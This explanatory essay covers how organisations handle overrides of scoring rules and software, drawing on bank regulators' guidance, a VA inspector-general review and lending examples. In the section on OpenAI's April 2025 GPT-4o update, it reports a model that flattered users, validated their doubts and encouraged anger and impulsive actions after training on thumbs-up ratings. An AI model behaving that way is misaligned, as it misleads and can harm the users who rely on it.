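In the earlier example of close calls, 78 of the lender's 90 overrides involved applicants with scores from 600 to 699. If the lender left that range to officers' judgment and stopped counting overrides there, it would report 12 overrides among the other 750 files, or 1.6%. Under the OCC's method, the cut-off for counting would be 700. The 55 applicants with scores from 650 to 699 whom officers approved would become low-side overrides, and the total would be 100. The officers' decisions are the same in all three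 counts. The OCC's figure overstates disagreement, since the lender asked officers to use their judgment in that range, but it does include those decisions. Reporting that range separately would be clearer.

Overrides can also happen outside the organisation. The researcher Dan Immergluck warns in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Perspectives on Credit Scoring and Fair Mortgage Lending* that a lender could let its mortgage brokers make discriminatory overrides and so record few or none of its own. A lender that uses brokers should therefore include their decisions in its override figures.

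The San Francisco Fed's claim that frequent overrides suggest a mismatch with the lender's policies also appears in the St. Louis publication. It comes from a statement the organisers asked contributors to discuss, and the organisers offered no data for it. Whoever handles the disagreement should still have the authority to recommend changing the policy instead of the ranking rule.

### What happens when nobody reviews overrides

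The US Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA) kept recording overrides after it stopped reviewing them regularly. Its staff decide disability claims with software that calculates ratings and payment dates and warns of possible errors. The software doesn't rank claims, but staff can overrule it much as a loan officer overrules a score. The Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general (VA OIG) checked 244 of an estimated 50,800 overrides from April to September 2024 for its *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026).

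The results differed sharply by type, which a single override rate would have hidden. Inspectors sampled 46 overrides from three types, which made up about 24,100 of the total, and found all 46 warranted. The other two types involved warnings against re-examining a veteran unnecessarily and against rating the same symptoms twice. Of these 26,600 overrides, an estimated 5,200 were wrong and another 4,700 were right but had no valid justification, a combined 37%.

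The estimates also depend on weighting. In the sample, 96 of the 198 overrides of the two troubled types were unwarranted (48%), but the estimate for all such overrides is only about 20%. The sample presumably over-represented re-examination overrides, which were unwarranted far more often but made up only about 660 of the 26,600.

In January 2018, VBA assigned its quality teams to review overrides. It removed the review procedures in February 2019 and the duty itself in July 2020. Staff had found the records slow to sort, and most of the overrides had turned out to be correct. When the inspectors visited four offices, each had unreviewed overrides from as far back as 2017 or 2018, and one had more than 15,000. Some staff didn't know that the software had tools for reviewing them. The summary dashboard covered only 90 days at a time, included overrides that staff had already reversed, and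 didn't show which ones had been reviewed.

Most of the overrides were correct, which VBA could have treated as a reason to examine the software. Under the 2011 bank guidance, overrides that keep improving results are often a sign that the underlying model needs work. The VA OIG had already reported in 2025 that one of the calculators produced inaccurate dates. Yet in 2026 it made five recommendations about staff guidance, override reviews and tracking tools, and did not directly recommend that VBA correct the calculators. That omission could be reasonable if the calculators are nearly always right, since 24,100 justified overrides might be a small share of all their results.

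VBA's own reviewers had found that about 64% of overrides of the disability-rating calculator, one of the three types that passed, were accurate, while the inspectors considered all 24 in their sample warranted. If the true share were 64%, a random sample of 24 would almost never be all good. The two reviews therefore probably used different standards or looked at different kinds of cases. VBA had no published guidance on what makes a justification valid, so reviewers had little to help them apply consistent standards. It has accepted all five recommendations and plans to restore the reviews and replace the dashboard.

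### Deciding in advance what an objection can do

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and finished the rollout on 25 April.

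The update made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and later said that releasing it was "the wrong call".

The favourable results were less independent of the training than they looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Its user trials also relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, so they were likely to reward sycophancy too. None of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. The testers were the only people in the process with a good chance of noticing it.

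A week after the release, OpenAI promised to treat problems with such things as deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. These commitments don't specify how many testers must object or who makes the final decision.

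The case is weaker evidence that a release should stop whenever testers feel uneasy. These testers hadn't identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they object to half of all updates, blocking all of those would seriously slow development. A company could instead decide beforehand that objections from two testers delay a release for a week, while other people compare answers from the old and new versions without knowing which is which. Objections would then lead to an investigation even if nobody could yet explain what was wrong.

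Some disagreements never produce an objection because people don't see the cases they would have decided differently. Scheduled tests can reveal these disagreements. West Monroe, the consultancy that compared an AI sourcing bot with its own recruiters for six months, runs similar tests twice a year, according to IT Brew. A fault that appears just after one test could still go undetected for nearly six months, so scheduled tests work best alongside continuous monitoring.

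The original test used the recruiters' choices as the standard. To find out whether those choices were better than the bot's, the firm could interview some candidates chosen only by the bot and some chosen only by recruiters, without telling interviewers which were which.

### Who should own the decision

Under the 2011 guidance, the people who validate a model should generally not be responsible for developing or using it, or have a stake in the result. In a dispute over overrides, both the rule's builders and the approvers should give evidence, but someone else should make the final decision, because the builders have a reason to blame careless approvers and the approvers have a reason to blame the rule.

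An independent reviewer also needs enough power to change something. The OCC wanted validators to have explicit authority to challenge developers and users, and to report to someone with influence in the bank. It suggested looking for cases where a bank had changed its models because of the validators' work. That is a sensible test, but a reviewer who knows about it may recommend changes to appear influential, so well-argued decisions to keep a rule should count too.

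Under the 2026 guidance, reviewers still need expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about change, but the rigour of the review matters more than their position in the organisation. This helps small lenders that can't afford a separate validation department. The 2011 guidance already allowed builders and users to do some of the work, as long as an independent person reviewed it critically and did further checks. A lender with five officers and one analyst could have the analyst prepare the figures and an internal auditor make the decision.

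A committee can include both people who know the files and people who are more independent. Chris Aldridge of Fifth Third Bank, another contributor to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publication, describes a weekly second review of every denied mortgage application from a minority applicant. The review committee included the mortgage business manager, who could explain how the business worked, and compliance and community affairs staff, who had less reason to defend its decisions. It reviewed individual denials, but a similar group could advise on the ranking rule. One named person should still be responsible for the decision, because a committee can easily postpone it.

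### Deadlines and interim safeguards

The OCC estimated in 1997 that a new scoring model may need 12 to 24 months to develop and validate, and that borrowers' creditworthiness may not become apparent until 18 to 24 months after a loan. The lender should therefore set deadlines for investigating the disagreement and deciding what to do, because a deadline for fixing the rule would be either unrealistic or too distant to be useful.

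The lender also needs to protect applicants in the meantime. The options in the Federal Reserve's 2011 letter include adjusting the model's output, restricting its use and relying on other models. A lender could have a second officer read the affected files, or stop using the score for one type of applicant. Telling officers to override the score more freely would be risky, since the officers may be wrong rather than the score.

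OpenAI could act quickly because it still had the previous version. It first reduced the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in every conversation. It then restored the old model, which took about 24 hours. A lender that has kept its old scorecard running can also switch back to it quickly, unless the old scorecard has the same fault.

Leaving the rule alone can also be the right decision. In 1997 the OCC accepted this for changes that were small and likely to be brief, but warned that a bank would keep making more bad loans if the change proved permanent. A decision to wait should therefore have an expiry date, after which the owner must review the evidence again.

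### A policy for the lender

The lender in the running example could fit its policy on one page. No regulator prescribes these figures, and a hospital would need much shorter deadlines.

| Part | What the lender writes down |
|---|---|
| Measure | High-side and low-side override rates for all reviewed files, by applicant type, including any borderline band |
| Baseline | Override rates over the past two years, and a yearly blind review of how often officers disagree with one another |
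| Trigger | A CUSUM alarm confirmed by blind review, overrides that consistently improve results, or one error from a list of dangerous ones |
| Owner | An internal auditor who neither built the rule nor approves loans |
| Deadline | Blind review within 30 days of an alarm, and a decision within 60 |
| Interim safeguard | A second officer reads the affected files until the decision takes effect |
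| Record | The evidence, the decision, the reasons and the date of the next review |

In the earlier example, the CUSUM raised an alarm in month 6, and 12 of the 15 additional overrides involved self-employed applicants. The auditor would start the safeguard at once. At 20 minutes per file, the second readings for 100 self-employed applicants would take about 33 hours each month.

By day 30, the blind review might show that officers disagree with the rule on 24% of self-employed applicants and with one another on 15%. If the difference is larger than chance would explain, the trigger is met. By day 60, the auditor still won't know who is right, because the loans are too recent. A reasonable decision would be to keep the model for now, require proof of income from self-employed applicants, and use a lottery to approve some of those whom officers reject, so that repayment data become available.

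The record should explain that choice and state what would change it. For example, the auditor could write that the lender will retrain the model if proof of income predicts repayment in the first year's loans, and will tell officers to stop their extra deduction if the lottery borrowers repay as well as the score predicts. The lender should also log events that could affect the figures, such as a new marketing campaign or a change in policy. The OCC recommended such a log in 1997 and noted that many banks didn't keep one. Without it, an investigator may spend weeks looking for a fault in the rule when an advertising campaign aimed at the self-employed caused the alarm.
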